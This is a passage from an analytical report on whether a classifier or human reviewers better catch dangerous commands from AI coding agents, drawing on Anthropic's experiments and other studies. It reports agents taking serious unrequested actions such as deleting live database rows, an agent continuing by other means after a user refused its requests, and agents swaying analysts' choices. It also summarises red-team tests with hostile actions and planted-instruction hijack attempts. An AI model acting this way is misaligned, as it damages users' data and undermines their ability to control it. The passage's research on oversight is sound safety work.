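| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. The shortfall suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

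The six extra catches require a lot of human attention. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. If people reviewed every prompt in addition to the classifier, and did as well as these testers, they would stop one more dangerous command for about every 175,000 prompts (1,053 ÷ 6 × 1,000). At five seconds a prompt, they would spend more than 240 hours on each extra catch. That could be worth it to save a company's only copy of its data, but not to save a file that somebody can restore in a minute.

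Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. Even early in a session, they blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, not understood the commands, or not cared what happened to a test environment. Fatigue may not explain all of the later drop either. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when the dangerous command would appear. If testers who clicked through prompts quickly were more likely to see it late, part of the drop reflects differences between testers.

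The experiment probably makes people look worse than they would be on their own projects, where they know which folders matter and would have to live with the damage. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% could mean that everyone catches about one in seven, or that a small group catches nearly all of them and the rest catch none. In the second case, the careful group might do better than the classifier and would be right to keep the prompts. As with the bail judges, an average can't show who should have the final say, and here we have no record of past decisions. The vendor could have distinguished the two cases by planting several dangerous commands in each session.

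The experiment also did not count safe commands that either side blocked, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from March partly fills this gap for the classifier, although it comes from an earlier version and different actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, that rate would mean between four and five wrong blocks for each right one. These wrong blocks are spoiled decisions, but most do little harm because the agent usually finds another way to continue. There is no matching figure for the testers.

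Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it chose the commands and the comparison. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest flaws to reverse, so it is good evidence that the classifier stops more of the dangerous commands than people do when they click through the existing prompts in a long test session.

People may not always be this bad at approving an agent's actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some decided whether to approve each action, some had an AI model review the actions, and the rest set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. People who reviewed each action themselves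 blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the unwanted actions than the rules did, and the model blocked 14.5 points more than the rules. People's advantage of about 5.6 points over the model could easily be due to chance.

Yan's participants had an easier job because they saw 18 prompts instead of dozens, the prompts were about everyday matters, and the agent overstepped often enough to give them good reason to stay alert. The model also wasn't Anthropic's classifier. But their tasks are closer than a programmer's to what people do in a general-purpose app, which is another reason to be cautious about applying the August figures to the October change.

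### Harm in ordinary sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for flagged sessions in auto mode was 2.4%.

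Unlike the testers' sessions, these had real stakes, but the comparison is weaker evidence of cause because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flag a session for an action that the classifier blocked, that harmless session counts toward auto mode's total and lowers its percentage.

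Under "manual approval", a harmful action could still run without a person seeing it. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of the rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, which may explain some of its advantage. Manual approval might have looked better if it had ignored them too.

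Two outside organisations also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a safety company, supplied deliberately hostile actions, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions, and none succeeded. This second result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because Anthropic's latest models gave in to only 0.09% of the attacks, or less than one in 720, with no permission checks at all. Neither test included human reviewers.

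Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. This seems inconsistent with its finding that people stop only one in seven dangerous commands, but it makes sense if people who review a few important changes are much more alert than people who click through hundreds of routine ones. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and even fresh reviewers stopped only 17% of dangerous commands. On the evidence so far, users who follow the advice would be safer if they also ran the classifier.

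Claude Code also returns to manual approval when the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The user, who may not have watched any of those attempts, then has to judge an agent that has already tried several things it shouldn't have. The plant operators Bainbridge described were in much the same position when an alarm went off.

### Where users push back

Users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. As with the police in Durham, frequent agreement is only weak evidence of inattention. The 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. To get a figure comparable to the 13.6%, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans and count how many people noticed.

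The contrast does show that users who approve almost every command don't approve everything. Unlike a one-line command, a plan is usually in ordinary language, arrives at a natural pause, and concerns what the user wants, which they know better than any classifier.

Experienced users also supervise differently. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

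This may be a sensible way to use limited attention, but the figures don't show that it catches more errors. An agent that keeps stopping for approval gives the user fewer chances to interrupt, so some rise in interruptions is almost automatic once users stop approving each step. People who use a tool 750 times may also have been different from other users from the start. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in only 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users are also unlikely to interrupt in time to prevent a deletion that takes a second.

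If people stopped approving commands and concentrated on the larger decisions, the agent might still influence those decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the researchers had assigned the agent to favour. This isn't necessarily automation bias, since such questions often have more than one reasonable answer. But an analyst whose choice depends on how the agent was instructed is a weak independent check on the agent's choices.

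### Helping reviewers instead of replacing them

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the same problem in almost the opposite way. They agree that users stop paying attention to prompts, citing Anthropic on approval fatigue, but blame the design of the agents and of the jobs around them. Their slogan is that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they want developers and employers to protect reviewers' attention as a scarce resource.

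Mitchell and colleagues' proposals include grouping related changes so that a person can review them together, asking for explicit verification before a step with serious consequences, and having users write down their own view before they see the agent's. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and stop rewarding sheer volume of output. They could also plant known errors in the agent's work, and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use against its staff.

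They also warn that developers may treat an approval as a sign of success and use it to train the next model. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training could produce agents whose plans are confident, simple and hard to question. Salerno and colleagues see a related problem with tools that learn a user's preferences from past decisions, since someone who clicks "allow" 50 times may only be in a hurry. Replacing the prompts with a classifier would remove many of these misleading approvals, but it would also remove the few refusals that someone had thought about.

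The two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals include automatic checks for matters that need no judgement, and Anthropic keeps a person for high-stakes changes. They disagree about whether a person or a classifier should normally check everything in between. Anthropic has data to support using the classifier, while most of the evidence for using a person comes from studies of earlier kinds of automation. But Anthropic compared its classifier only with its existing approval prompts, not with a reviewer who had better prompts, more time and a reason to care.

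Showing people fewer prompts would probably not be enough. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who gets tired, not a study of real people, to show that sending more actions to a person can make the whole system less safe. Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of the same calculation. Suppose a filter flagged 89% of dangerous commands and passed them, with few others, to a fresh reviewer who stopped 17% of the dangerous ones. Together they would stop about 15% of all dangerous commands (0.89 × 0.17). This is three times the 5% that people stopped after 50 prompts, but the filter would stop 89% if it blocked the commands itself.

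Yan also found that fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Those who set rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked the fewest unwanted actions. They could have written firm rules, but they set 114 of 140 to "ask", which sent the decision back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel safer than they were.

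A sandbox limits what an agent can do whether or not anyone is paying attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%. But the protection depends on how well the sandbox is set up, and agents often need access to something outside it to do useful work.

Giving users better information seems more promising than showing them fewer prompts, although it is also untested here. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should show whether an action can be undone and how. They also want users to be able to refuse a whole approach, not just a single command. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent continue by other means, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

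A fair test would repeat Anthropic's experiment with better prompts. One group would see the existing prompts, another would see each command's effect in plain words, and a third would see only the actions that the classifier flagged as doubtful. Everyone would get several dangerous commands and a known set of safe ones, preferably in projects they cared about. If reviewers with the better prompts still stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier, the case for replacing human approval as the routine check would be much stronger.

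### Errors that a permission check cannot catch

A classifier that blocks dangerous actions does only part of an overseer's job. In the fruit-fly analysis where an agent used one fly to represent the whole group, no command was dangerous or unauthorised, so neither Anthropic's classifier nor a user reading the approval prompts would have had a reason to block anything. The scientists found the mistake because they knew how the analysis ought to work.

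Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork at that laboratory for the research institute Data & Society, describe another task in which an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, checked the data with a plot of the left and right legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines moved together, he would know at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

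Ryo's plot is a good example of what reviewers need, because it takes seconds to read and tests something that matters. It draws on his knowledge of flies, which a prompt showing a command would not. But it wouldn't reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that doesn't adjust for this when it moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, which would barely change the plot.

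The laboratory also tried to prevent errors by giving the agent instructions in advance. A short prompt left the agent to choose its own method, which it might choose badly, while a long one specified so much of the method that the scientists had done part of the work themselves. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt but cost more to run. Like Sterz and colleagues, Passi and Singh conclude that the power to intervene is of little use without knowledge and control. They closely observed only a few people testing agents, so their fieldwork can't show how often such experts catch or miss errors.

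Fewer permission prompts could leave users more time for this kind of checking, but they may not use the time that way. Teams that produce 25% more pull requests also have 25% more to review.
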